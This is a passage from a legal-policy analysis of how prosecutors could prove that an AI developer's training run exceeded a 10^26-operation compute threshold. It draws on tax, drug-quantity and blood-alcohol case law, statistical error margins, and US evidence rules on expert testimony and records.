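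Using two clusters isn't suspicious in itself. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one was large enough. Heim and colleagues also warn that a developer could divide a run between providers to avoid a reporting threshold, as some bank customers split cash transactions. They argue that this would be impractical for a model far above the threshold, since a developer ten times over it would need more than ten large providers. A developer training a model at 1.08 × 10^26 would need only two.

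A single provider can usually link a customer's machines through its own network records. When there are two providers, neither sees the whole run, and the prosecutor has to compare their records. Several kinds of evidence could connect the clusters:

- Clusters that train one model at the same time have to exchange updates, so both providers may have records of regular traffic between them.
- If the laboratory moved a run from one provider to the other, a large transfer of saved parameters should fall between the end of one job and the start of the next.
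- Two models trained from separate random starting points have unrelated parameters, so an expert with a checkpoint from each cluster can test whether they came from the same run.
- The same engineers, project name or budget code may appear on both accounts.

Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the speed of a customer's cluster as well as the customer's total use. A customer that runs a very large cluster for three weeks and then leaves may never cross a threshold with that provider. The cluster's speed would still show that the customer was working at the scale of a large training run, which would give investigators a reason to ask where the customer went next.

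If the accounts are in different company names, for example because a subsidiary paid for the second cluster, the prosecutor must prove who controlled the work as well as which model the cluster trained. She must also rule out the ordinary possibility that a second team was training something else. A surviving list of the laboratory's projects would help, as would a witness who could say what the other team was doing during those 90 days.

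## Judging whether the margin is large enough

The laboratory with two rented clusters used an estimated 1.08 × 10^26 operations, only 8 per cent above the threshold, and a modest amount of unrelated work on one cluster would bring the training total below it. If the estimate had been 5 × 10^26, the same amount of unrelated work would still leave the total above the threshold. A margin somewhere between those two would be enough to leave jurors sure, but no court has had to decide how large it must be for training compute. Courts have spent decades deciding how well a prosecutor must prove other quantities that nobody measured at the time, such as unrecorded income, heroin already sold, and the alcohol in a driver's blood hours before a breath test.

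### Hidden income

In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction for tax evasion of a married couple who ran a hotel, bar and restaurant. The government could not list the takings they had hidden, so it used the net worth method. Investigators valued the couple's assets at the start and end of 1948, added their living expenses to the increase, and treated the total as income unless it had an innocent source. The couple's wealth had grown by about $32,000 that year, while they had reported $10,211 of taxable income.

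The Hollands answered that they had started with more than $100,000 in old savings, mostly in $100 bills, which they had kept in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box. The government had no direct evidence against this. It showed that, while supposedly holding the cash, the couple had lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20, left $35,000 of debts unpaid and lived apart for some eight years to save money. It also showed that the hotel was a likely source of the new wealth. The hotel seemed busier than under its previous owner but reported about a quarter of that owner's profit, and the Hollands had destroyed the till tapes.

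The Court called the method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that judges must scrutinise it closely. The government must establish the taxpayer's starting wealth with reasonable certainty and follow up any lead the taxpayer gives that investigators can reasonably check and that would show innocence if true. If it doesn't follow up such a lead, the judge may treat the lead as true and find the case too weak for a jury. Evidence of a likely taxable source is enough to link the new wealth to income. The U.S. Supreme Court added in *United States v. Massei* (1958) that the government doesn't need this evidence if it rules out every nontaxable source. Guilt still requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, "though not to a mathematical certainty".

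A prosecutor can treat chip time as the government treated the Hollands' money. The laboratory that rented 48,000 H100s for 80 days had a tracker showing 9.0 × 10^25 operations, although its step times implied about 1.18 × 10^26. If the laboratory says that its speech team had the whole cluster for 19 days in March, investigators can check that lead against the scheduler, the team's messages and any speech model that resulted. If they don't, a judge following *Holland* could accept the explanation, and the provable total would fall to 9.0 × 10^25. A vague claim that other groups sometimes used the machines gives investigators much less to check.

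The Court also warned that proof of growing wealth over several years may not show how much income belonged to a particular year. Similarly, a year of unexplained chip time does not show how much compute went into a particular model.

A related method starts from bank deposits. In *Gleckman v. United States* (1935), which concerned a Minnesota bootlegger, a federal appeals court reasoned that a single deposit proves little about tax, but that regular deposits by someone with a lucrative business are strong evidence of income. Investigators subtract loans, gifts and transfers between accounts, and treat the rest as receipts. An expert can use cloud invoices in the same way, subtracting idle time, failed work and other projects from the chip-hours billed. Any error in those subtractions carries over into her result.

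Prosecutions for failing to file a tax return are the closest parallel to a compute offence, because they also depend on a threshold. A person must file once gross income reaches a statutory minimum. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2015), the government need only prove that income reached that minimum, and it may use indirect proof when it lacks direct evidence. In *United States v. Bianco* (1976), for example, the government relied on evidence that spending exceeded the minimum and that the money did not come from nontaxable sources. How far income exceeded the minimum does not affect guilt. If a business's receipts exceed the cost of its goods by enough to trigger the duty to file, the business must then produce evidence of any other offsetting expenses. A judge might similarly expect a developer to produce some evidence that part of a run was unrelated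 work, although the burden of proof would stay with the prosecution.

### Drug quantities

Prosecutors face a similar problem with the weight thresholds in federal drug law, because they rarely have all of the drugs. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, lets a chemist test random samples and extrapolate to the whole if there is an adequate factual basis for doing so and the method meets accepted standards of reliability.

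*United States v. Shonubi* (1997), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, involved a good extrapolation and a bad one. Charles Shonubi landed at JFK Airport from Nigeria with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. A chemist weighed the heroin in four randomly chosen balloons and extrapolated to all 103, getting 427.4 grams, a figure nobody disputed on appeal. But the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips and wanted to sentence him for those loads too.

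Weinstein had data on 117 other Nigerian couriers arrested at the same airport after swallowing heroin. The government's statistician had a computer draw seven of their loads at random, add them up and repeat this 100,000 times. He estimated a 75 per cent probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the earlier trips. The appeals court rejected the estimate because the statistics described other people, and the court required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi himself had done, such as his own drug records or admissions. It ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams, with an increase for obstructing justice.

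*Shonubi* was about sentencing, where judges normally apply a lower standard of proof and can be lenient about estimates. In another case, the Third Circuit (2021) upheld a large estimate because judges have to estimate when dealers work covertly, and appeals courts defer to reasonable estimates. The prosecution can't rely on that leniency when quantity is an element of the offense.

Shonubi's defence statistician, Michael Finkelstein, pointed out that the four balloons were a random sample, whereas the earlier trips could differ from the last one in ways that biased the comparison. Surviving telemetry can also be a random sample or a biased one. The laboratory with 48,000 chips crossed 10^26 if the chips averaged more than 30.5 per cent of their peak over the 80 days. Suppose that counters survive for 12 days chosen at random, and show an average of 36 per cent with a typical daily variation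 of 4 percentage points. Standard sampling theory then gives more than 99 per cent confidence that the average for the whole run was above 32 per cent. If the 12 days survive only because the software overwrote everything older, they are the end of the run, and the calculation fails because the chips may have run at a different speed earlier. Meta's chips, for instance, slowed down near the end of training Llama 3.1, when the company trained the model on its longest passages.

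Two later cases applied these ideas to quantity as an element. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Pauling* (2019), the government had to prove that John Pauling and a supplier known as Low had conspired to distribute at least 100 grams of heroin. Pauling had distributed more than 200 grams in total, but only the conspiracy with Low counted. Wiretaps accounted for 89 grams. For the rest, prosecutors relied partly on a customer who had ordered 14 grams by asking for the "same thing as last time", which implied an earlier 14-gram sale that would have brought the total to 103. But Pauling had other suppliers, and nothing showed that the earlier 14 grams came from Low. Prosecutors also cited Low's remark that he had "a nice amount" left, which could have meant less than the missing 11 grams. The jury convicted, the trial judge set aside its finding on quantity, and the appeals court agreed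 with the judge in what it called a close case.

Eddie Cotto lost on similar figures in *United States v. Cotto* (2023), a nonbinding Second Circuit decision. He conceded 79 grams, and the government had to prove 21 more. His associate had told an informant that 29.1 grams seized by the police were "the week's worth", which gave the jury a rate of sale for Cotto's own group. Because the conspiracy had lasted more than a year and witnesses described regular sales, the jury could infer at least one more such week.

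An engineer's message that a run was performing 1.5 × 10^24 operations a day would serve the same purpose. If the scheduler showed that the run lasted 80 days, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Proof that all the company's clusters together performed twice the threshold would repeat the government's problem in *Pauling*, because the jury would not know how many of those operations went into the model named in the charge.

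### Blood alcohol

Police stopped Raul Mata in Texas, and a breath test more than two hours later showed an alcohol level of 0.19. The legal limit was 0.10. The offence depended on his level while driving, so a state expert calculated backwards and told the jury that a man with that result would have been between 0.13 and 0.23 at the time of the stop. The whole range was above the limit, but in *Mata v. State of Texas* (2001) a majority of the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that the judge should not have admitted the calculation.

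Alcohol in the blood rises as the body absorbs a drink and falls as the liver removes it, so a single late test does not show whether the driver's level was rising or falling. The expert did not know Mata's weight, what he had drunk or eaten, or when he had stopped. He assumed a "normal drinking pattern" and conceded that someone who had gulped a lot of spirits just before the stop could have been under 0.10. He also changed his figures between the pre-trial hearing and the trial. The court said that several tests soon after the stop could support a reliable estimate even if the expert knew little about the driver, but that with one late test he would need to know much more.

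Judge Womack, dissenting in *Mata*, thought the testimony useful because the expert had told the jury he was describing an average person. Judge Johnson, concurring, attributed the difficulty to the law, which applied the limit at the time of driving instead of the time of testing.

An estimate of the minimum compute may be too high if it relies on figures for an average developer. Suppose a laboratory's chips could have performed at most 4 × 10^26 operations, and an expert applies the 30 to 50 per cent utilisation typical of large runs. She estimates 1.2 to 2.0 × 10^26 operations, all above the threshold. But if the laboratory used most of the time to generate attempts for reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the total could be little more than 4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. She needs facts about this run, such as its step times, just as the Texas expert needed to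 know what Mata had drunk and when.

### How far the comparisons hold

The cases support a working rule that the prosecution does not need an exact compute figure if the lowest one the evidence reasonably allows is above the threshold. The rule applies only if the evidence concerns the defendant's own model and investigators have checked the innocent explanations. No court has stated this rule for training compute, and each case is an imperfect comparison.

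The net worth method assumes that most new wealth comes from taxable income. At a large developer, however, most chip time may go into experiments, so an unexplained surplus of chip-hours is weak evidence about any one model. The analogy is much closer for a start-up that rented one cluster and released one model. Taxpayers also have a legal duty to keep records, so missing books look more suspicious than missing training logs. In *Holland*, the U.S. Supreme Court worried that an honest person might be unable to recount his financial history. That concern is weaker for a company with an engineering staff, which can usually say what its machines were doing.

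The heroin thresholds apply to the whole mixture, so when Pauling added 20 grams of cutting agent to 10 grams of heroin, all 30 grams counted. With compute, the parties can dispute what counts. If the alleged total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the court may have to rule on whether operations used to generate synthetic data count before the jury can decide whether the total crossed the threshold.

Training compute is in one way easier to estimate than a past blood-alcohol level, because a model's design and the number of training tokens largely determine how many operations its training takes, while people absorb alcohol differently for reasons that nobody records. But alcohol researchers have run controlled experiments since the 1930s and still disagree about how to estimate an earlier level from a later test. For training runs above 10^26 operations, a defence expert could fairly say that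 nobody outside the largest companies knows what chip utilisation is normal.

### From an error range to a margin

One way to set the floor is to take the lowest reasonable value for every input. This is simple to explain but can be far too strict. If three inputs are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of being as low as its assumed value, the chance that all three are that low is 1 in 8,000. The prosecutor must exclude reasonable doubts but need not rule out every conceivable combination of low values.

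The alternative is to put an error range on the total and ask how far above the threshold the estimate has to be. Suppose an expert is 90 per cent confident that the true total is within a factor of 3 of her estimate. Suppose also that her errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, so that she is as likely to be more than three times too high as more than three times too low. There is then a 5 per cent chance that the true total is below a third of her estimate. If the threshold is 10^26 and her estimate is 3 × 10^26, the probability that the true total is above the threshold is 95 per cent.

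For 99 per cent she needs more room. On a normal curve, 5 per cent of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre, and 1 per cent lies more than 2.326 below it. The distance between estimate and threshold must therefore grow by 2.326 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.414. Multiplying a distance on a logarithmic scale means raising the factor to that power:

required estimate = 10^26 × 3^1.414 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 operations.

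The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Expert's 90 per cent range | Roughly comparable to | Estimate needed for 95 per cent | Estimate needed for 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 either way | Good internal records | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.45 × 10^26 |
| Factor of 3 either way | Epoch AI's "Confident" grade | 3 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| Factor of 10 either way | Epoch AI's "Likely" grade | 1 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

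Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26, would pass the 99 per cent mark if it were accurate to within a factor of 3. If it were accurate only to within a factor of 10, the probability that Grok 4 crossed the threshold would be about 87 per cent. The quality of the records can therefore matter as much as the size of the run. A prosecutor with good logs could charge a developer that used 1.5 × 10^26, while one with only outside estimates might be unable to charge a developer that used five times as much.

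The table can help a prosecutor decide whether to bring a case, but it understates the difficulty if the prosecutor picks defendants because their estimates are high. Suppose that 90 models each took 5 × 10^25 operations and ten took 2 × 10^26, and that an outside method measures all of them with a factor-of-3 range. On average, about three models would have estimates of at least 3 × 10^26. Roughly one in nine models flagged this way would be lawful, compared with the one in twenty or fewer implied by the table, because lawful models outnumber the others and so produce more of the large overestimates.

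Errors in real estimates are also lopsided. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4's training compute ran from a third of the central estimate to a third above it. Lopsided errors can help the prosecution. If an expert counts only the operations in surviving logs, missing logs can only make her total too low. If she has also checked that she counted nothing twice and that she has the right run, she might need a smaller margin than the table gives.

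A second estimate reduces the margin needed only if its errors are at least partly independent of the first's. If two estimates each have a factor-of-3 range and their errors are fully independent, averaging them on the logarithmic scale narrows the range to just a factor of about 2.2, and the estimate needed for 95 per cent falls to 2.2 × 10^26. Operation counting and the hardware-time method often share errors, for example because the run belonged to another model, one engineer supplied the inputs to both, or a manager altered the logs before anyone copied them. The expert should list what her methods have in common before she claims that they confirm each other.

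### Whether reasonable doubt can be a percentage

The table uses 95 and 99 per cent because they are conventional in statistics, but the law has adopted neither figure. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) describes courts as extremely reluctant to explain what reasonable doubt means. When a Nevada trial judge told jurors that it was about seven and a half on a scale of ten, the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in *McCullough v. State* (1983).

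When asked privately, judges will put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judge Weinstein surveyed his colleagues before deciding *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a sentencing case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. Their figures ranged from 76 to 95 per cent, according to a passage from the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996) reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service. The same passage reports a small survey of jurors who read differently worded instructions, with averages between 79.4 and 93.9 per cent. *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, a later survey of state and federal trial judges, reports results close to those of earlier studies such as Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971).

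If an estimate has a factor-of-3 range, a judge who requires a 76 per cent probability that the threshold was crossed would need an estimate of only 1.6 × 10^26 operations, while one who requires 95 per cent would need 3 × 10^26. Weinstein's calculations of heroin quantity in *Shonubi* show the same sensitivity. He got 752 grams when he counted only the trips on which he thought it at least 95 per cent probable that Shonubi had carried drugs, and 2,110 grams when he used 50 per cent instead.

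The best-known argument against putting numbers on guilt is Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). Tribe was answering Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who had proposed showing jurors how a statistic, such as the rarity of a palm print, should change their estimate of the probability of guilt. He argued that jurors would give too much weight to numerical evidence and too little to unquantified doubts, such as whether somebody planted the print. He also argued that asking jurors to put a starting probability on guilt would undermine the presumption of innocence. Finally, he thought that telling juries to convict at 95 per cent would damage respect for verdicts, because society would be openly accepting a known risk of punishing the innocent.

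Finkelstein and Fairley replied that jurors already have to combine statistics with other evidence and do it badly without help. Others have pointed out that declining to state an error rate doesn't reduce it. Some newer writers accept that numbers matter but deny that a high probability is always enough. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that good evidence should be sensitive to the truth, meaning it would probably have been different if the defendant were innocent. By that test, an estimate from benchmark scores is poor evidence, because a model trained with half the compute on better data might have scored just as well. A checkpoint is better, since a shorter run would have left a lower step number. The test may also explain *Shonubi* better than any percentage does, because the records of 117 other couriers would have been the same whatever Shonubi had carried.

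English courts have been wary too. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case with DNA evidence, the defence invited jurors to use Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating probabilities, to combine all the evidence. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial and said the approach drew juries into needless complexity.

The jury in a compute trial must hear numbers, because the element is itself a number. But Tribe's warning about doubts without numbers still applies. An expert who is 99 per cent confident that the model crossed the threshold may have accounted only for errors in utilisation and token counts. Suppose there is also a 3 per cent chance that the logged run did not produce the charged model, and a 2 per cent chance that a work-sharing record is false. If these doubts are independent, the probability that the model crossed the threshold is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 94 per cent. The expert should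 report the range for the quantity she measured, state her assumptions, and leave the probability of guilt to the jury.

### When a court can overturn the verdict

If the jury convicts on a thin margin over the threshold, the defence can ask the trial judge, and then an appeals court, to rule that the evidence was insufficient. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), due process forbids a conviction if no rational jury could have found every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. Judges applying this test view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and leave the credibility of witnesses to the jury.

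Review on appeal protects a developer far better against gaps in the evidence than against a jury's wrong choice between experts. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and the only expert estimates 1.2 × 10^26, with a range from 0.7 to 2.0 × 10^26. A rational juror could not be sure from her testimony that the total exceeded the threshold, so a conviction should be set aside, much as the drug-quantity finding was in *Pauling*. The court accepted that a further 11 grams might even have been probable, but held that this was not enough. Now suppose the prosecution's expert says the total was at least 1.1 × 10^26 and the defence expert says it was 0.8 × 10^26. The jury may believe the prosecution's expert, and an appeals court will normally let the verdict stand unless her minimum depends on an input that no evidence supports.

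Appeals courts do not always apply even this test strictly. Jon Newman, who wrote the 1997 opinion in *Shonubi*, complains in *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* that they sometimes fail to ensure the standard is observed. English appeal judges have a wider power, because they must allow an appeal if they think the conviction is unsafe. Under *R v Galbraith* (1981), an English trial judge must also stop a case if the prosecution's evidence, taken at its strongest, could not properly support a conviction.

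Failing to prove that a developer crossed a compute threshold may hurt the prosecution more than failing to prove the drug quantity did in *Pauling*. Pauling was still guilty of a lesser drug offence that has no minimum quantity, and he avoided only the five-year mandatory sentence. If a compute law makes the threshold part of the definition of the crime, there may be no lesser offence of which to convict the developer. Under *Burks v. United States* (1978), an appeals court's finding that the evidence was insufficient also bars a second trial, so a prosecutor who later found the missing logs could not use them to try the developer again for the same offence.

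## Presenting and contesting the estimate at trial

Suppose the government charges the laboratory that rented 48,000 H100s for 80 days. The laboratory's tracker shows 9.0 × 10^25 operations and leaves about 19 days of cluster time unexplained. An engineer wrote in a message that the team "extended the run", so the prosecution's expert treats the missing days as training and puts the total at 1.18 × 10^26. The defence will see how she reached that figure and ask the judge to exclude it before any juror hears it.

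### Disclosure before trial

Under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16, as tightened in December 2022, a defendant can demand a complete statement of the opinions the government's expert will give and the reasons for them. The expert must normally sign the statement, and must list her publications from the past ten years and the cases in which she testified in the past four. For a compute estimate, complete reasons should include every input, such as the chip count, the number format and the allowance for interruptions. Once the government has complied, it can demand the same disclosure for any expert the defence plans to call.

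An expert who uses an AI tool to sort log files should keep her prompts. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a civil case, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which a magistrate judge treated an expert's prompts as part of her method and ordered the plaintiff to hand them over. The order is on hold while the district judge reviews it, and civil disclosure rules go further than criminal ones, but a criminal court could reach the same view. Many of these tools belong to companies that might be defendants, and pasting a laboratory's logs into a rival's chatbot would probably break the court's confidentiality order.

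Prosecutors must volunteer evidence that helps the accused. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence violates due process if it is material to guilt or punishment. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended the duty to evidence held by others acting for the government in the case. If a Commerce Department analyst working with the prosecutors estimated that the training run used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the prosecutors should disclose her estimate even if they think it is wrong. They should also disclose any total below 10^26 that their own expert calculated and then discarded.

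### Trade secrets and the public courtroom

The calculation depends on figures that laboratories guard closely, such as the number of parameters and training tokens. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1835, directs judges to protect trade secrets, but only in cases under the chapter on economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Unless a compute law extended that statute to its own cases, the judge would rely on Rule 16(d) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which allows limits on disclosure for good cause. A typical order might let only the lawyers and named experts read the logs, on a computer with no internet connection.

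The judge could not keep the figures from the defence, because the quantity of compute is an element of the offence and the defence must be able to check everything behind it. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), by contrast, the Third Circuit held that men accused of conspiring and attempting to steal the technology behind the cancer drug Taxol did not need the actual secrets to defend themselves. The developer already has its own secrets, so the harder problem is information from other companies. If a rival supplied utilisation data for comparison and refused to let the defence see it, the expert would probably have to drop the comparison.

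A defendant who prefers a closed trial can't decide this alone, because the press and public have their own right to attend criminal trials, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980). Under *Waller v. Georgia* (1984), a judge who closes a courtroom over the defendant's objection must find an overriding interest, close no more than necessary and consider alternatives first. Courts apply a similar test when the press objects.

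The jurors could read the exact inputs on paper while the witness referred to "Run A" in open court. The total could be public without revealing the inputs, because outsiders who know only the product of parameters and tokens can't work out either number.

### Whether the judge admits the estimate

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, her testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules, says that the 2023 amendment put this standard in the rule's text because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

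The standard for admitting evidence is lower than the standard for proving guilt, so a judge might admit an estimate that is too uncertain to support a conviction on its own.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) lists factors for judging the reliability of expert testimony: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among specialists. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen for reliability to testimony from engineers and other technical experts, and confirmed that the list is flexible.

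**Testing and error rates.** An expert can test operation counting on the defendant's own software by running the training program for a few steps under a tool that counts operations, then comparing the count with the formula's result. PyTorch, a common software library for training models, includes such a tool. The comparison gives her an error figure for this model, although the tool's count will omit any unusual operation it doesn't support.

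Outside estimates are harder to test because the tester needs a true figure to compare them with. Epoch AI checked its benchmark method against models with published compute, but the developers had supplied those figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' self-reported compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

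In a small experiment, *FLOP Around and Find Out* used signals such as power use to estimate the operations in 88 training workloads whose totals were known, run on two old Nvidia V100 chips. The best version had a median error of 10.4 per cent. When the researcher disguised the work, the median error under the most effective disguise rose to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent too low. That error would make a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations look like 7.1 × 10^25. It would help a guilty developer rather than convict an innocent one, but a judge could reasonably doubt that any error rate measured on two old chips holds for 48,000 newer ones.

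The European Commission and several research groups have published versions of the formulas, but as of December 2026 there is no known agreed standard for measuring training compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* offers the industry's own principles and calls for clear standards. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that measurement and record-keeping are inconsistent across the industry, and in some cases between divisions of one large company. The lack of a standard would not by itself exclude an expert, but the judge would expect her to justify each choice that a standard would have settled.

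**Acceptance.** Engineers routinely use both operation counting and the hardware-time method. This matters most in states that still follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), which admits a new scientific technique only if specialists in the field generally accept it. New York and Illinois both do, so the estimate would have to pass that test in a prosecution for any compute offence either state created. Casper and colleagues and the industry body disagree about which activities to include, so their disagreement doesn't show that specialists reject the arithmetic.

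A calculation from complete logs should therefore be admissible. An estimate from chip-hours might be too, if the utilisation figure comes from evidence about the run. An estimate from benchmark scores probably should not be. In *Kumho Tire*, an engineer concluded that a burst tyre was defective after looking at it and feeling it. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony because the question was whether his approach, whatever its general merits, could support a conclusion about that particular tyre. The defence would similarly argue that Epoch AI's methods, which suit the study of broad trends, cannot support a conclusion about a particular training run.

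An admitted expert can testify that the total exceeded 10^26, but Rule 704(b) forbids her to say that an executive on trial knew it. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), however, the Supreme Court allowed an agent to testify that most drug couriers know they are carrying drugs, because the jury still had to decide whether the defendant knew. By analogy, someone who has managed large training runs might testify that most executives who approve them know how much compute is planned.

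### Getting the records into evidence

The expert's arithmetic is worth little unless the jury can also accept the records underneath it. Different records enter by different routes.

| Evidence | Usual route | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices and scheduler logs | Business records | Somebody prepared or edited them after the investigation began |
| Automatic chip readings | Machine output, certified under Rule 902(13) | The reading measures something other than operations |
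| Copied checkpoints and servers | Digital fingerprints, certified under Rule 902(14) | The copy is genuine but comes from another run |
| Employees' messages and run plans | The company's own statements, offered against it | An individual defendant did not write or adopt them |
| Totals drawn from huge logs | Summary under Rule 1006 | The summary contains assumptions |
| A consultant's calculation | The consultant's testimony | The consultant is absent |

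Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it, but they admit business records if someone with knowledge made them in the ordinary course of work, at about the time of the events recorded, and nothing suggests that they are untrustworthy. A table that the cloud provider compiled for the prosecutors last month would not qualify, but the meter readings it was based on might.

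Most appeals courts don't treat a fully automatic reading as hearsay, because no person made a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit admitted a Google Earth image with a marker that the program had placed automatically from coordinates. The court explained that a marker placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. A chip's logged power reading is like the automatic marker, while an engineer's note that "we averaged 40 per cent" is like the one labelled by hand.

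Rules 902(13) and 902(14), added in 2017, let a qualified person certify electronic evidence in writing, provided the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge it. Rule 902(13) covers the output of a system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies, which the certifier usually verifies with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it was computed from. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules stresses that a Rule 902(13) certificate establishes that output is authentic, but not that it is reliable. A certificate could prove that a reading of 100 per cent came from the laboratory's chips without proving that the chips were running near their peak speed.

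Logging one reading a minute from 48,000 chips over 80 days produces about 5.5 billion entries. Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary to prove the content of records too voluminous to examine in court, if the other side can inspect the originals. A total of chip-hours is a summary, but multiplying that total by an assumed utilisation is expert opinion, so the prosecutor should present the two steps in separate exhibits.

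*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) affects cases where one person does the analysis and another testifies. An analyst tested drugs but had left the laboratory by the time of trial, so a substitute gave his own opinion based on her notes. The Supreme Court held that jurors could credit his opinion only if they took her findings as true. The defendant may therefore have a right to cross-examine her if her statements were "testimonial", which roughly means made mainly for use in a prosecution.

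Ordinary training logs aren't testimonial, because engineers write them to run the cluster, but a spreadsheet of token counts that a contractor made for the prosecutors very likely is. According to the committee, courts disagree about whether *Smith* only bars an expert from telling jurors what an absent analyst found or also bars her from relying on those findings, and most seem to take the stricter view. The prosecutor should therefore call the contractor to testify or have the prosecution's expert redo the count from the original logs.

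### The rule on machine-generated evidence

The committee has tried for several years to write a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert to explain it. A first draft of Rule 707, published in August 2025, would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that this wording could cover routine material such as location data. The wording might also have covered chip telemetry.

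In May 2026 the committee redrafted Rule 707 to use the term "artificial intelligence" and added that the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert, but it didn't send the new draft out for comment. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that panellists invited to an October meeting in Boston struggled to separate AI output from ordinary software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Rule 707 is still only a proposal.

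Its absence should matter little in a compute trial. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who argues that the existing rules already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable, and that the gap concerns lay witnesses. A compute expert will testify in court, so Rule 702 applies to her software. She may still prefer a simple method. In *FLOP Around and Find Out*, a small neural network produced the 10.4 per cent error, while a formula based on power alone had an error of 12.9 per cent. But the neural network was the easiest method to fool, and a jury would find it much harder to follow than the formula.

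### What the defence will attack

The defence may accept every measurement and argue that the expert counted the wrong things. This argument fails if the judge has already ruled on which activities count and the expert has followed the ruling. She could damage the prosecution's case most by miscounting compute for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. According to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, policies typically count only the student's training, and leave out the teacher's training and the compute used to generate its outputs. Training DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train its teacher. Adding the teacher's training in such a case would raise the total more than thirtyfold, and jurors who learned why might distrust her other figures.

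The defence will also say that she assumed the utilisation. Her average of 36 per cent is the 40 per cent calculated from the laboratory's step times, reduced by a tenth for interruptions on the basis of Meta's experience. She should admit that the allowance comes from another company and show how much her estimate depends on it. If the chips ran at 40 per cent, they would have had to stand idle for nearly a quarter of the 80 days to keep the total below 10^26, and stoppages that long should appear in the scheduler records. She could avoid the argument with a checkpoint saved after about 56 trillion tokens, because training a model with 300 billion active parameters on that many tokens would cross the threshold at any utilisation.

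Without that checkpoint, the claim that **the cluster was shared** is more dangerous to the prosecutor, because her total depends on the 19 unexplained days. Each day of training at her average rate adds about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, so the laboratory falls below the threshold if other work took up more than about 12 of those days. The engineer's message that the run was extended doesn't help much, because it would also be true of a three-day extension. The prosecutor would need scheduler entries or a witness to show that the extension lasted at least a week. She may point out that the laboratory produced no speech model or other product in those days, but under *Griffin v. California* (1965) she may not invite jurors to hold an individual defendant's silence against him.

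Sometimes the run belonged to someone else, such as a partner company using the laboratory's account. Comparing a checkpoint from the cluster with the released model can help show whether the run produced that model, because a fine-tuned model should still resemble the checkpoint it came from. The comparison doesn't show who ordered the training, so the prosecutor also needs the contracts, the payment records and evidence of who gave the instructions.

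The defence's argument that the logs are incomplete is strongest against an expert who filled the gaps with an average, because the defence can fairly say that she supplied the evidence herself. The argument has little force if she counted only the recorded steps. The government may also have lost data that it once held. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped the accused violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith, but defence counsel can still ask jurors to consider why the data disappeared.

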